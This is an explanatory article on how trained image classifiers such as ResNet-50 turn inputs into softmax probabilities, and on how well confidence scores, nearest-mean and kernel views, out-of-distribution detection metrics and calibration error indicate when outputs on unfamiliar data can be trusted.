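# How trained classifiers label new inputs, and how far their outputs can be trusted on unfamiliar data

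## What a trained classifier does with a new input

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a name from a fixed list, such as "goldfish" from a list of a thousand animals and objects. Modern image classifiers are mostly neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic. Training repeatedly adjusts the constants in this arithmetic, called weights, using labelled examples. After training, the weights stay fixed and the network is used to label new pictures. Many of these pictures resemble the training examples, but the network also returns a name for those that come from a different camera or hospital and those that show something not on the list.

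Researchers disagree about how far to trust the label a classifier gives a picture unlike anything in its training data. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, warned that a medical model could give a confident diagnosis for a case it should flag for a doctor. They also found that the probability a classifier assigns to its chosen label tends to be lower for unfamiliar inputs, often enough to help detect them. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, think this whole approach is mistaken, because a network trained only to tell its own classes apart doesn't have to learn what separates them from everything else. Both positions depend on a short calculation that the network carries out for each new input.

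### From pixels to a label

ResNet-50, a fifty-layer network from Microsoft Research, is a convenient example. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) trained it on ImageNet's 1.28 million photographs, each with one of 1,000 labels. More accurate networks now exist, but most of them end in the same few steps. PyTorch, a free software library for neural networks, provides trained copies. The current copy ranks the right label first for 80.9% of test photographs, according to the library's documentation page *resnet50*.

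Suppose the classifier is given a photograph of a goldfish. Software first resizes the photograph to 232 pixels along its shorter side, cuts out the central square of 224 by 224, and rescales the red, green and blue values to a standard range. The network then receives a block of 150,528 numbers (224 × 224 × 3). An older set of weights for the same network requires a resize to 256 pixels instead, and PyTorch's *Models and pre-trained weights* warns that the wrong preparation can lower accuracy or produce incorrect outputs. Usually no error message appears, because the network processes badly prepared numbers exactly as it processes good ones.

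The layers then transform the block. Most of them slide small filters across the previous layer's output and record how strongly each filter responds at each position. The grid of positions shrinks from 112 by 112 to 7 by 7, while the number of responses at each position grows from 64 to 2,048. Averaging each response over the 49 remaining positions gives a list of 2,048 numbers called the feature vector, written h. *Identification of Star Clusters in M31 from PAndAS Images* (2025) tabulates this step for the same architecture applied to telescope images. Each entry of h measures roughly how much of some visual pattern the picture contains, though no person chose the patterns and many have no obvious name.

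The rest of the classifier's computation depends only on the feature vector h, so two pictures with the same h get the same output, however different they look to a person.

The last layer, the linear head, holds for each class j a weight vector wⱼ, also 2,048 numbers long, and a constant bⱼ. It multiplies the feature vector with the weight vector entry by entry, sums the products and adds the constant:

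zⱼ = wⱼ · h + bⱼ

The result is the logit of class j, a raw score that can be positive or negative and has no unit. ResNet-50 computes a thousand logits, one for each class, such as tench, goldfish or great white shark. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, write the computation this way both for networks built from sliding filters and for vision transformers, a newer design. The two differ only in how they compute h. Under certain conditions, ranking the classes by logit gives the same order as ranking them by the distance from h to each class's average feature vector.

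A formula named softmax turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to one:

pⱼ = exp(zⱼ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z₁₀₀₀))

People read pⱼ as the probability of class j. This reading is accurate only if the classifier is calibrated, so that, for example, predictions made at 80% are right 80% of the time. The largest of the thousand probabilities is called the confidence. Softmax never changes the order of the classes, so a program that needs only the top label can skip softmax and pick the class with the largest logit. PyTorch's sample code applies softmax, then prints the name of the most probable class and its probability as a percentage.

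In this formula, the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so logits of 3 and 1 yield the same probabilities as logits of 103 and 101. Because the formula uses an exponential, each additional point of difference multiplies the odds between two classes by about 2.7, and a modest lead in logits becomes a large lead in probability. Hendrycks and Gimpel attribute many of neural networks' overconfident predictions to this fast growth.

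The program never looks anything up in the training set when it labels a new input. A standard network stores weights shaped by its training examples instead of the examples themselves. The file for ResNet-50 contains 25,557,032 numbers and takes up 97.8 megabytes, or fewer than 100 bytes per training photograph, while a single 224 by 224 colour crop needs about 150,000 bytes uncompressed. He and colleagues ran batches of 256 images through the network for up to 600,000 rounds, or about 120 passes over the whole collection. After every round, an algorithm shifted the weights slightly in the direction that would have raised the probability of the correct labels. Comparing a new picture directly with the training data requires running the training set through the finished network again and storing the resulting feature vectors, or some summary of them, with the weights.

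### Hard and soft predictions

Programs differ in how much of the softmax output they report. A hard prediction is only a label, either the top class or the yes or no from comparing a probability with a threshold. A soft prediction gives a probability for each class. PyTorch's sample code falls in between, printing the top class with its probability and dropping the other 999 classes.

Suppose a toy network has two features and two classes. Class A has the weight vector (2, 0), class B has (0, 2), and both constants are zero. For a picture with the feature vector (1.5, 0.5), the logit of A is 2 × 1.5 + 0 × 0.5 = 3, and the logit of B is 0 × 1.5 + 2 × 0.5 = 1. Softmax gives A a probability of exp(3) / (exp(3) + exp(1)) = 20.1 / 22.8, or 88%. For a picture with the feature vector (1.1, 0.9), the logits are 2.2 and 1.8, and A's probability is 60%.

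If a classifier assigns one picture to class A with 88% confidence and another with 60%, the hard label is A for both. Someone who sees only the labels can't tell that the second was close to a toss-up. A yes-or-no output separates the two only if its threshold is between 60% and 88%. At 50% both pictures count as A, and at 90% neither does. Whether 60% is high depends on the number of classes. With two classes the confidence can't drop below 50%, so 60% is near the minimum. With a thousand classes the minimum is 0.1%, and a confidence of 60% means that one class has more probability than the other 999 together.

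Soft predictions also lose information. Softmax divides 100% among the listed classes whatever the logits are, so it cannot output "none of these". A picture with the feature vector (0.1, 0.1), which contains very little of either pattern, has logits of 0.2 and 0.2, and the output is 50% for each class. A picture with the feature vector (1.5, 1.5), which contains a lot of both patterns, has logits of 3 and 3, and the output is again 50% for each. Softmax has removed the difference between "neither" and "both" that was present in the logits. This seems to matter in practice. Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, observed that unfamiliar images tend to have smaller feature vectors than familiar ones, and that warning scores that keep this size information were among the most consistent across their tests.

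When an input belongs to none of a classifier's classes, the classifier does not necessarily give those classes roughly equal probabilities. Li and colleagues imagine a classifier of cats and dogs that receives a picture of an aeroplane. Neither label is right, but if the aeroplane has some feature that separates cats from dogs, the classifier may choose one with high confidence. In an actual experiment, Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, and its confidence averaged 91%.

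### Familiar and unfamiliar inputs

Researchers call an input in-distribution when it comes from the same source as the training data, and out-of-distribution, or OOD, when it comes from a different one. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) reported finding no formal definition in earlier work, so they supplied one in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a suite of tests for methods that detect unfamiliar inputs. Roughly, a source is OOD if nearly everything it produces is something the training source would almost never produce. Their example is a picture of a car when the training data consists of animal pictures. The definition applies to pictures together with their labels, but a detector receives only the picture.

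Inputs can be unfamiliar in two ways. Under covariate shift, a known class appears in a new form, such as a goldfish in a cartoon. Under semantic shift, the class itself is new, as with the aeroplane above. The usual test sets for covariate shift are altered versions of ImageNet. According to *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* (2026), ImageNet-R consists of sketches, paintings, cartoons and other artistic renditions, and ImageNet-C applies 15 kinds of damage, such as noise, blur and simulated weather, at five levels of severity.

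If x is the input and y its class, covariate shift changes p(x), the mix of inputs, but not p(y|x), the right label for a given input. Papers agree on this definition but define semantic shift in different ways. Wang and colleagues hold p(x) fixed and let p(y|x) change, and *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) does almost the same, whereas *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) defines it as a change in p(y), the mix of classes. Holding p(x) fixed must be an idealisation, because adding photographs of a new kind of thing also changes the mix of inputs. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) likewise notes that a change in the classes also changes the inputs.

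The formulas matter less than what people want the system to do. The survey holds that a model should make no prediction when an input belongs to a new class. It should still label a blurry dog "dog", so Zhang and colleagues count covariate-shifted images as in-distribution. Li and colleagues use the term more literally and count them as OOD. The choice affects test scores. A detector that flags every cartoon goldfish does well under the literal convention and badly under the other. Wang and colleagues describe a tension between tolerating a change in appearance and detecting it, and their tests separate changes in appearance from new classes. Many older tests mixed the two. A photograph from Places, a collection of scenes, differs from ImageNet in both content and appearance, so a detector that flags it could be reacting to either.

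Unfamiliar inputs also vary in how much they differ from the training data. For a classifier trained to recognize goldfish and tench, a photograph of another kind of fish is near out-of-distribution (OOD), and a close-up of a brick wall is far OOD. Near-OOD inputs are generally harder to detect. A common near-OOD test set for ImageNet classifiers is SSB-hard, which has 49,000 images from 980 categories in the larger ImageNet collection that are not among the 1,000 training categories. A common far-OOD test set is Textures, which contains images of surface patterns.

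The boundary between near and far is partly a convention. *OpenOOD* (2022), the first version of the test suite, used "near" for sets with only a semantic shift and "far" for sets that also look obviously different. In the later version, Zhang and colleagues sort sets by content where they can. For CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes from aeroplane to truck, other pictures of objects such as bottles and apples count as near, and digits, textures and scenes count as far. ImageNet's thousand classes are too varied for this, so they put the sets on which existing detectors performed poorly in the near group. On ImageNet, near OOD is therefore harder than far OOD to some extent because of how the groups were chosen. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier avoid this by measuring distances with CLIP, a separate network trained on images and their captions. Whether a picture is near or far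 also depends on the data the classifier was trained on. Under their measure, SVHN, a set of pictures of digits, is at a middle distance from CIFAR-10 but far from TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet.

### Scoring how strange an input is

A detector computes a single number for each input, the OOD score, and compares it with a threshold. If the score is above the threshold, the system treats the input as unfamiliar. The simplest score is one minus the confidence. In the toy network, the picture at 88% then scores 0.12 and the picture at 60% scores 0.40, so a threshold of 0.3 accepts the first and rejects the second. Other scores use the logits, or distances between feature vectors. Researchers test each score by computing it for a set of familiar images and a set of unfamiliar ones, then measuring how well it separates the two sets.

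The usual summary is the AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of unfamiliar inputs correctly flagged against the share of familiar inputs wrongly flagged, as the threshold varies. The area under it is the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets a higher OOD score than a randomly chosen familiar one. Suppose three familiar images score 0.02, 0.12 and 0.40, and two unfamiliar ones score 0.30 and 0.45. The unfamiliar image has the higher score in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1, though papers often print these as 50 and 100.

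AUROC depends only on how a score ranks inputs, so confidence can be high on unfamiliar inputs and still distinguish them from familiar ones. The classifier of handwritten digits had an average confidence of 91% on pure noise, yet confidence separated noise from real digits with an AUROC of 0.90 because the real digits mostly got even higher confidence. A person who read the 91% on its own would be badly misled, but a detector that compared each input's confidence with the values typical of real digits would usually be right. The same score does less well for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, where Zhang and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.76 on near OOD and 0.85 on far OOD.

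A working system uses only one threshold, though, and an average over all thresholds can overstate or understate its performance. So papers also set the threshold where the detector accepts 95% of familiar inputs, and report the share of unfamiliar inputs it accepts there. This is called the false positive rate at 95% true positive rate, or FPR95, and lower is better. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) used it for their headline result in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*. For a network trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on unfamiliar images from TinyImageNet, a detector using plain confidence accepted 34.7% of the unfamiliar images, while one using their adjusted version of confidence accepted 4.3%.

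FPR95 measures different things depending on which inputs a paper calls positive. Liang and colleagues call the familiar inputs positive, as do recent papers such as *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) and *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026). Zhang and colleagues call the unfamiliar inputs positive, so their FPR95 is the share of familiar inputs that the detector wrongly flags once its threshold is strict enough to catch 95% of the unfamiliar ones. The two values need not be close. AUROC is the same under either convention, as Hendrycks and Gimpel point out, because reversing both the labels and the score leaves every pairwise comparison intact.

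Neither measure depends on how rare unfamiliar inputs are. In a set of 10,000 images, 100 of them unfamiliar, a threshold that accepts 95% of the familiar images wrongly rejects 495 of them. At an FPR95 of 34.7%, the detector also rejects about 65 of the unfamiliar images, so only 12% of the images it rejects are unfamiliar. Cutting the FPR95 to 4.3% raises the number of unfamiliar images rejected to about 96, but raises their share of all rejections only to 16%. Hendrycks and Gimpel therefore also report a measure that depends on the proportions of familiar and unfamiliar inputs. The best threshold for a real system depends on how much harm a missed unfamiliar input and a false alarm would each do.

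## The view that networks classify by resemblance to training examples

Several researchers have argued that a network's arithmetic amounts to comparing a new picture with either the average training example of each class or all the training examples at once. The comparison can't be literal, because a standard network keeps no training pictures. If the researchers are right, a picture of something new gets its label from whatever training data it resembles, and the label depends heavily on what counts as resemblance.

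### Classifiers that compare directly

The k-nearest-neighbour method, or k-NN, stores the feature vector and label of every training example. To classify a new input, it computes the input's feature vector, finds the k closest stored vectors and takes a vote among their labels. If k is 5 and the neighbours are three goldfish and two tench, the hard prediction is "goldfish" and the soft prediction gives goldfish 60%.

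Thomas Cover and Peter Hart proved in *Nearest Neighbor Pattern Classification* (1967) that even a single neighbour goes a long way. Let R* be the lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve on the data, and M the number of classes. As the number of stored examples grows without limit, the error rate of the one-neighbour rule is at most

R* × (2 − M × R* / (M − 1))

This error rate is never more than twice R*. With two classes and an R* of 5%, the bound is 9.5%. The proof assumes that the stored examples and the new inputs are drawn independently from the same source, so the bound covers only familiar inputs. It also assumes that the class probabilities vary fairly smoothly from point to point. The bound does not guarantee anything about a particular finite collection, in which the nearest stored example may be far from the new input.

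Jake Snell, Kevin Swersky and Richard Zemel replaced the individual examples with averages in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning* (2017). Their network learns to compute feature vectors that lie close to the mean of their own class, called the class's prototype. To add a class, a user only has to average the feature vectors of a few labelled examples. The classifier applies softmax to the negative squared distances between a new input's feature vector and each prototype, so the class with the nearest prototype gets the highest probability.

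In *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (2018), Nicolas Papernot and Patrick McDaniel search the training data for an input's nearest neighbours at every layer of an ordinary network. They give a prediction low credibility if the neighbours' labels conflict with it more than is usual for held-out examples. Other researchers use the distance to the neighbours as an out-of-distribution score.

CLIP, a network trained on images and captions, classifies pictures by comparing them with words. The user writes a phrase for each class, such as "a photo of a goldfish", and a text network turns each phrase into a vector. CLIP picks the class whose vector is closest in direction to the picture's vector. A network can therefore classify by explicit comparison without comparing the input with stored training examples.

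### Why a linear head can do the same

An ordinary classifier seems to work differently, since its last layer multiplies and adds and never measures a distance. The two calculations can nevertheless give identical results. Write μⱼ for the mean of class j. Expanding the squared distance from h to μⱼ and taking minus half of it gives

−½‖h − μⱼ‖² = μⱼ · h − ½‖μⱼ‖² − ½‖h‖²

The last term, −½‖h‖², is the same for every class, so dropping it changes neither the top-ranked class nor the softmax probabilities, which depend only on differences between logits. The remaining terms are a dot product plus a constant, which is the form of a logit. A linear head is therefore a nearest-mean classifier if its weight vectors are the class means μⱼ and its constants are −½‖μⱼ‖².

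Suppose, for example, that the toy network from the previous section has class means of (2, 0) for A and (0, 2) for B, the same as its weight vectors. The constants should then both be −2, and since they are equal, zero works just as well. The picture with the feature vector (1.5, 0.5) has a squared distance of 0.5 to A's mean and 4.5 to B's. Minus half of these is −0.25 and −2.25, a difference of 2. The logits of 3 and 1 also differ by 2, so softmax gives A 88% in both cases. Snell and colleagues, who pointed out this equivalence for their own method, don't halve the distances, which makes the probabilities more extreme and would give A 98%.

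The identity alone shows very little about real networks, because the weight vectors of a linear head don't have to be class means. Points can even be chosen to fit a head that has already been trained. Adding the same vector v to every weight vector raises all the logits by the same amount, v · h, which doesn't change the output. With 1,000 classes and 2,048 features, some v gives every class the constant that the distance formula requires, as long as no weight vector lies in the flat space spanned by the others. Nearly every head of this size is therefore a nearest-point classifier for some set of points. The substantive claim, that these points are the averages of each class's training examples, has to be checked by measurement.

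### Neural collapse

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, measured it. They were interested in what happens when training continues after the network already labels essentially all of its training examples correctly. They found four regularities, which they named neural collapse:

1. The feature vectors of each class's training examples bunch ever more tightly around their class mean.
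2. The class means, measured from the average of them all, approach equal lengths and equal angles, as far apart as possible. With C classes, the cosine of the angle between any two is −1/(C − 1), which makes the angle 180° for two classes, 120° for three and just over 90° for a thousand.
3. The weight vectors of the linear head line up with these centred class means, apart from an overall scale.
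4. The network's label becomes the class with the nearest mean.

The fourth regularity follows from the first two under certain conditions. Papyan and colleagues proved this using earlier results on the best linear head for a fixed set of feature vectors, one for squared error and one for the loss commonly used to train classifiers. They added the assumption that bunching and even spacing are complete. The weight vectors must then be proportional to the centred means. Because the means are all the same length, the ‖μⱼ‖² term in the distance formula is also the same for every class, so the largest logit always belongs to the nearest mean.

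The experiments covered seven image collections: MNIST and SVHN (digits), FashionMNIST (clothing), CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, STL-10 and ImageNet. The team trained three types of network (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) on each collection at many learning rates, 480 models in total, and kept the model with the lowest test error for each combination of collection and network type. To check the fourth regularity, they labelled every test image twice, once with the linear head and once by finding the nearest class mean, computed from training images. The share of test images on which the two labels differed tended towards zero as training went on.

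This is good evidence that a linear head can come to act as a nearest-mean classifier without anyone designing it to, but weaker evidence about the networks people use in practice. On ImageNet, Papyan and colleagues trained on 600 images per class without the usual random crops and flips, and their 152-layer ResNet finished with a test accuracy of 64.5%. PyTorch's 50-layer version reaches 80.9%. The 152-layer ResNet's accuracy also fell slightly during the extra training, from 65.4%, although the median change across all combinations of network and dataset was a gain of 0.35 percentage points. The test images came from the same sources as the training images. The proof implies that in a fully collapsed network the linear head and the nearest-mean rule also agree on unfamiliar pictures, but the team didn't measure how closely real networks follow the rule there.

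In *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022), Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran tested whether the feature vectors of new images cluster by class the way those of training images do. On five of the same datasets, they compared the spread within each class with the spread between class means, separately for training and test images. The training features usually clustered, although some networks on CIFAR-10, SVHN and STL-10 kept a visible spread within classes. The test features didn't collapse in any setting. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the test spread remained even when the researchers assigned each test image to its nearest cluster, correct or not.

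Hui and colleagues also argue that new images could not fully collapse onto the correct points. Their definition requires the collapse to occur for training sets of any size. A network trained on ten images would then have to place every new image exactly at the point of its most probable class, so its features would give the best possible classification. No training method can learn that much from ten images. In their experiments, larger training sets made the test features bunch more and the training features bunch less.

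These results mostly concern the first regularity, so they don't refute neural collapse as a whole. A test image can land far from every class mean and still be closer to one than to the others, which is enough for the nearest-mean rule to label it. The network's label and the nearest-mean label can therefore agree on nearly all test images even though the images stay scattered in feature space. But a new picture of a goldfish doesn't land in the same place as the training goldfish. Even new pictures of familiar classes lie some distance from the means, which matters when that distance is used as a warning that an input is unfamiliar.

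Collapse also discards information. Hui and colleagues give the example of sorting ten kinds of picture into two groups of five, such as animals and objects. If all the pictures in a group end up at one point, no later classifier using these features can tell the five kinds apart, and its accuracy on the ten kinds can't exceed 20%. Real networks don't collapse this far, but the researchers found that partial collapse was also associated with lower accuracy. They trained a ResNet-18 to separate animals from objects in CIFAR-10, saved copies at different stages and trained each copy further to recognise eight individual kinds. The copies with more collapse ended up less accurate on this second task.

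Networks can also classify well without collapse. Hui and colleagues point to networks trained for less than one full pass over their data, as many large models are. These networks don't fit their training examples closely enough to collapse, yet they can perform as well as networks that do collapse. Resemblance to class means therefore results from a certain style of training, and a particular classifier may not have it.

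### The kernel argument

Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, made a far more general claim. Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, argued that a trained network's output is approximately a weighted sum of similarities between the new input and every single training example. A kernel machine is an older type of classifier that computes such a sum openly:

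f(x) = a₁K(x, x₁) + a₂K(x, x₂) + … + aₘK(x, xₘ) + b

Here x is the new input, x₁ to xₘ are the training examples, and K is the kernel, a function that measures how similar two inputs are. Training sets the weights aᵢ and the constant b, which then stay fixed.

The argument starts with how a training step on one example, xᵢ, changes the network's output for another input, x. Each input has a gradient, a list of how much the output for that input would change if each weight rose slightly. Gradient descent, the standard training method, corrects an error on xᵢ by moving the weights along the gradient for xᵢ. This also changes the output for x, by roughly the size of the error times the dot product of the two gradients. The change is large if the same weights matter to both inputs and very small if different weights do.

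Adding up these changes over the whole of training gives the final output. For infinitely small steps the result is exact:

f(x) = f₀(x) − Σᵢ ∫ L′ᵢ(t) Kₜ(x, xᵢ) dt

Here f₀(x) is the output before training, and L′ᵢ(t) is the slope of the loss for example i at time t, which indicates how strongly and in which direction the output for that example needs to move. Kₜ(x, xᵢ) is the dot product of the two gradients at time t. Domingos calls the integral of Kₜ over training the path kernel. He rewrites the formula as a kernel machine in which aᵢ is the negative of an average of the slopes L′ᵢ(t), and b is f₀(x).

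A linear model shows how training examples can be "in" the weights. Suppose f(x) = w · x, with w starting at (0, 0), and there are two training examples: (1, 0), whose target is 1, and (0, 1), whose target is −1. One gradient descent step of size 0.5 on half the summed squared error changes w to 0.5 × (1, 0) − 0.5 × (0, 1), or (0.5, −0.5). For the new input (3, 1), the model computes 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1. Comparing the new input with the training examples gives the same result, because its dot products with them are 3 and 1, which are then weighted by 0.5 and −0.5. The program can therefore delete both examples and keep only w. Domingos makes the same point about deep networks, whose weights he describes as the training examples laid on top of one another. A picture could therefore be compared with 1.28 million training photographs using a 98-megabyte file that doesn't contain them.

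Two pictures are similar in this sense if the network's outputs for them respond to the same weights, even if they don't look alike to a person. Domingos gives the example of a sine wave, whose peaks are all close together by this measure however far apart they are along the axis.

### Objections and exact versions

The formula's main weakness is that its weights depend on the new input. The average that defines aᵢ counts each moment of training in proportion to Kₜ(x, xᵢ), which depends on x, as does b, the output before training. Domingos acknowledges both points in a remark after the proof, and replies that the weights still play a familiar role, since examples that mattered more during training count for more. The dependence is a bigger problem than this reply suggests, because if the weights may vary freely with x, any function can be written as a weighted sum of similarities by choosing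 weights that give the right answer for each x. The theorem does restrict the weights, so it has content, but that content is in the integral over training rather than in the resemblance to a kernel machine. Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022), in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, reached a similar judgement. They found the varying weights hard to interpret and preferred to stop at the integral, where the network's rate of change at each moment is exactly a kernel machine.

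One attempt to fix the weights, in *On the Equivalence between Neural Network and Support Vector Machine* (2021), moves the size of each L′ᵢ into the kernel, leaving weights of only +1 or −1. This requires that no example's L′ᵢ change sign during training. In *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models*, Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023) objected that the resulting function isn't a kernel, because it weights one of its two inputs by that input's loss, so swapping the inputs changes the result. Theorems about kernels therefore can't be used, but the formula still splits the output into one contribution per training example.

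Bell and colleagues then derived a version for training steps of ordinary size. Within each step, they hold the training examples' gradients fixed, as the training program does, and average the new input's gradient along the straight line from the old weights to the new. The output is then exactly a sum of kernel machines, one for each training step. These merge into a single kernel machine if the slopes of the loss stay constant during training. The standard classification loss meets this condition when the output is the logarithm of the probability, since the slope for the correct class is then always −1. Well-learned examples still lose influence, because their gradients shrink. The network must also initially give every input the same output, which the researchers arranged by setting the last layer to zero. To keep the kernel symmetric, they tag each input as a training example or not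 and compute its gradient accordingly. The same picture can therefore have two representations, which is mathematically legitimate but a little odd for a measure of resemblance.

The exact kernel formula matched the outputs of a network with one hidden layer, trained on three artificial clusters of points, to the limit of the computer's precision. For a small image network trained on MNIST, it matched only with the averaged gradient evaluated at 200 points within each step. With one point per step, which is equivalent to the earlier approximation, the match was poor.

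The method needs a copy of the weights from every training step. For a ResNet-50 trained for 600,000 steps, the copies alone would take up about 59 terabytes, and the method would still have to compute gradients for 1.28 million photographs. So for large classifiers, the comparison with training examples describes where an output came from, but hardly anyone could use it to identify which examples were responsible.

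Other work brings the theorem closer to everyday training. Courtois and colleagues allow steps of finite size, which adds an error term that grows with the sum of the squared step sizes. In one of their tests, with 10,000 steps of size 0.01, this sum is 1, so the theorem alone doesn't guarantee that the error is small. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (Guo, He and Morel, 2026) covers training on random batches and the popular optimisers, including Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight. Its result describes the output averaged over the random choice of batches, and also leaves an error, this one proportional to the step size. *Second-Order Path Kernel Interpolation Formulas in Machine Learning* (2026), by the same three researchers, works out the next correction, which depends on how sharply the loss curves around the weights. Both papers assume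 smooth networks, which excludes networks such as ResNet-50 that use ReLU, a common operation that replaces negative numbers with zero.

On balance the mathematics holds up, and the output of many networks can be written as a sum of contributions from training examples. Domingos also suggests that the theorem explains why networks become unreliable as an input moves away from the nearest training example, since kernel methods are known to do so when the data has many dimensions. That would follow if the path kernel faded with distance, but in the experiments of Bell and colleagues it did not. The influence of a training example wasn't proportional to its distance from the new input, and in most directions the kernel values grew as the input moved away from the training data. *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* (2021) reports that, for common designs, kernels derived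 from idealised, infinitely wide networks don't track ordinary distance either, which means that a sum of similarities can be dominated by examples far from the input.

Courtois and colleagues tried to test this view directly. They trained a network to fill in shapes given only their outlines. A simple rule solves this task perfectly by going along each row and switching between "outside" and "inside" at every crossing. The overlap between the network's answer and the correct one was 99.8% on ordinary test shapes but only 51% on a much more convoluted shape. The researchers concluded that the network had been interpolating between known shapes instead of learning the rule.

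Their other experiments make this hard to accept as a general law. In one, a network had to decide whether the middle of a row of 64 positions lay between two marks. After training on 1,024 examples by plain gradient descent, the method the theorem covers, it got all 2,016 possible inputs right, even though inputs equally close to a given example could need different answers. In a one-dimensional version of the filling task, a network built specifically for the rule made almost no errors on rows with 20 marks after training on rows with 10. If a sum of similarities can either reproduce a rule or miss it, then knowing that a network is such a sum isn't enough to predict how it will behave on unfamiliar inputs. Its behavior there depends on the kernel, which training shapes.

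### Some class is always nearest

The class-mean version of the view has the clearest consequence for unfamiliar inputs. A nearest-mean classifier labels any picture, even one of a brick wall, with the class whose mean is nearest to the picture's feature vector.

A network can assign the same probability to a picture near a class mean and to one far from it. In the toy network, a picture with the feature vector (10, 9) has squared distances of 145 to A's mean and 149 to B's. The difference of 4 is the same as for (1.5, 0.5), so A again gets 88%, although (10, 9) is about 12 units from A's mean and (1.5, 0.5) only 0.7. The information that separates the two pictures was in the term −½‖h‖², which dropped out because it was the same for both classes. A k-NN classifier would also have labelled both pictures, but it would first have had to compute their distances to the training examples, which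 a person could have inspected.

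## The view that the class probability is warning enough

A classifier gives every input a label, but its softmax output shows how probable it rated that label compared with the others. On one view, this is all the warning a user needs. The network already computes the logits, so comparing the largest probability with a threshold takes almost no extra computation. The check needs no retraining, no stored training examples and no unfamiliar inputs to learn from. It can catch both mislabeled familiar inputs and unfamiliar inputs, because confidence tends to be lower on both.

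### Confidence as a baseline

Hendrycks and Gimpel tested both claims on images, text and speech. They scored each test input by its largest softmax probability, with no further processing. They measured how well this score separated a classifier's right answers from its wrong ones. Then they added inputs from another source and measured how well the score separated these from the ordinary test set.

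The AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones was 0.97 on MNIST's handwritten digits, 0.93 on CIFAR-10 and 0.87 on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. The AUROC for telling photographs of scenes from CIFAR images was 0.95 with the CIFAR-10 classifier and 0.91 with the CIFAR-100 classifier. The method also worked on some text. A classifier trained to label film reviews positive or negative separated them from product reviews with an AUROC of 0.95.

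These scores may make the method seem more useful than it is in practice, because errors are rare. The CIFAR-10 classifier mislabeled 5% of its test images. If a person checked its least confident predictions, about 43% of them would be errors on average, though the share would vary with how many of the errors the person wanted to catch. That is far better than checking at random, but most of the checked predictions would still be correct.

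Confidence was worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs when they resembled the training data. For a classifier trained on 15 newsgroup topics, confidence separated those topics from five others with an AUROC of only 0.75. For a program that labels words as nouns, verbs and so on, trained on the *Wall Street Journal*, the AUROC was 0.80 on tweets and 0.61 on blog posts, which are closer in style to a newspaper. The program's average confidence on the blog posts was 93%.

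The probabilities were also unreliable when taken literally. The CIFAR-10 classifier's average confidence was 80% on the inputs it got wrong and 72% on photographs of scenes, which fit none of its classes. Hendrycks and Gimpel concluded that softmax probabilities are "not directly useful as confidence estimates", although the way these probabilities rank inputs is informative. They offered the method as a baseline for others to beat, so the view that nothing more is needed goes beyond what they claimed.

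Low confidence can also mean different things, as the toy network's "neither" and "both" showed. *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning & Deep Learning* (Fakour, Mosleh and Ramezani, 2024) gives the example of a cat-and-dog classifier that outputs 50% for a picture of both animals but 85% for a cactus. A threshold of 70% would flag the picture of both animals and accept the cactus. The review also describes a study in which softmax confidence detected unfamiliar inputs reasonably well, but only for deep networks, high-dimensional data and classes that are seldom ambiguous.

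### Measuring calibration

Ranking inputs by class probability is enough to decide which ones a person should check first. But a doctor deciding whether an 80% diagnosis justifies treatment needs that probability to be calibrated, meaning that about 80% of diagnoses given that probability are correct.

The usual measure of how badly calibrated a classifier is is called the expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, researchers sort test predictions into bins by confidence. In each bin they take the gap between average confidence and the share of correct predictions, ignoring its sign. The ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin:

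ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of predictions in bin m, and n is the total. Suppose a classifier makes 1,000 predictions:

| Confidence range | Predictions | Average confidence | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40–60% | 100 | 52% | 50% | 2 points |
| 60–80% | 200 | 71% | 62% | 9 points |
| 80–100% | 700 | 96% | 88% | 8 points |

The ECE is 0.1 × 2 + 0.2 × 9 + 0.7 × 8 = 7.6 percentage points, usually written as 7.6% or 0.076. This classifier is overconfident in every bin, but one that was underconfident by the same amounts would have the same ECE. The result depends somewhat on the choice of bins, and people commonly use 15.

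A low ECE doesn't make a classifier useful. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) point out in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* that a classifier can be perfectly calibrated by ignoring the input and always reporting how common each class is. With ten equally common classes, it would state 10% every time and be right 10% of the time. Because its confidence would never vary, it would have an AUROC of 0.5 as a warning of errors. A classifier can therefore have either good calibration or good ranking without the other.

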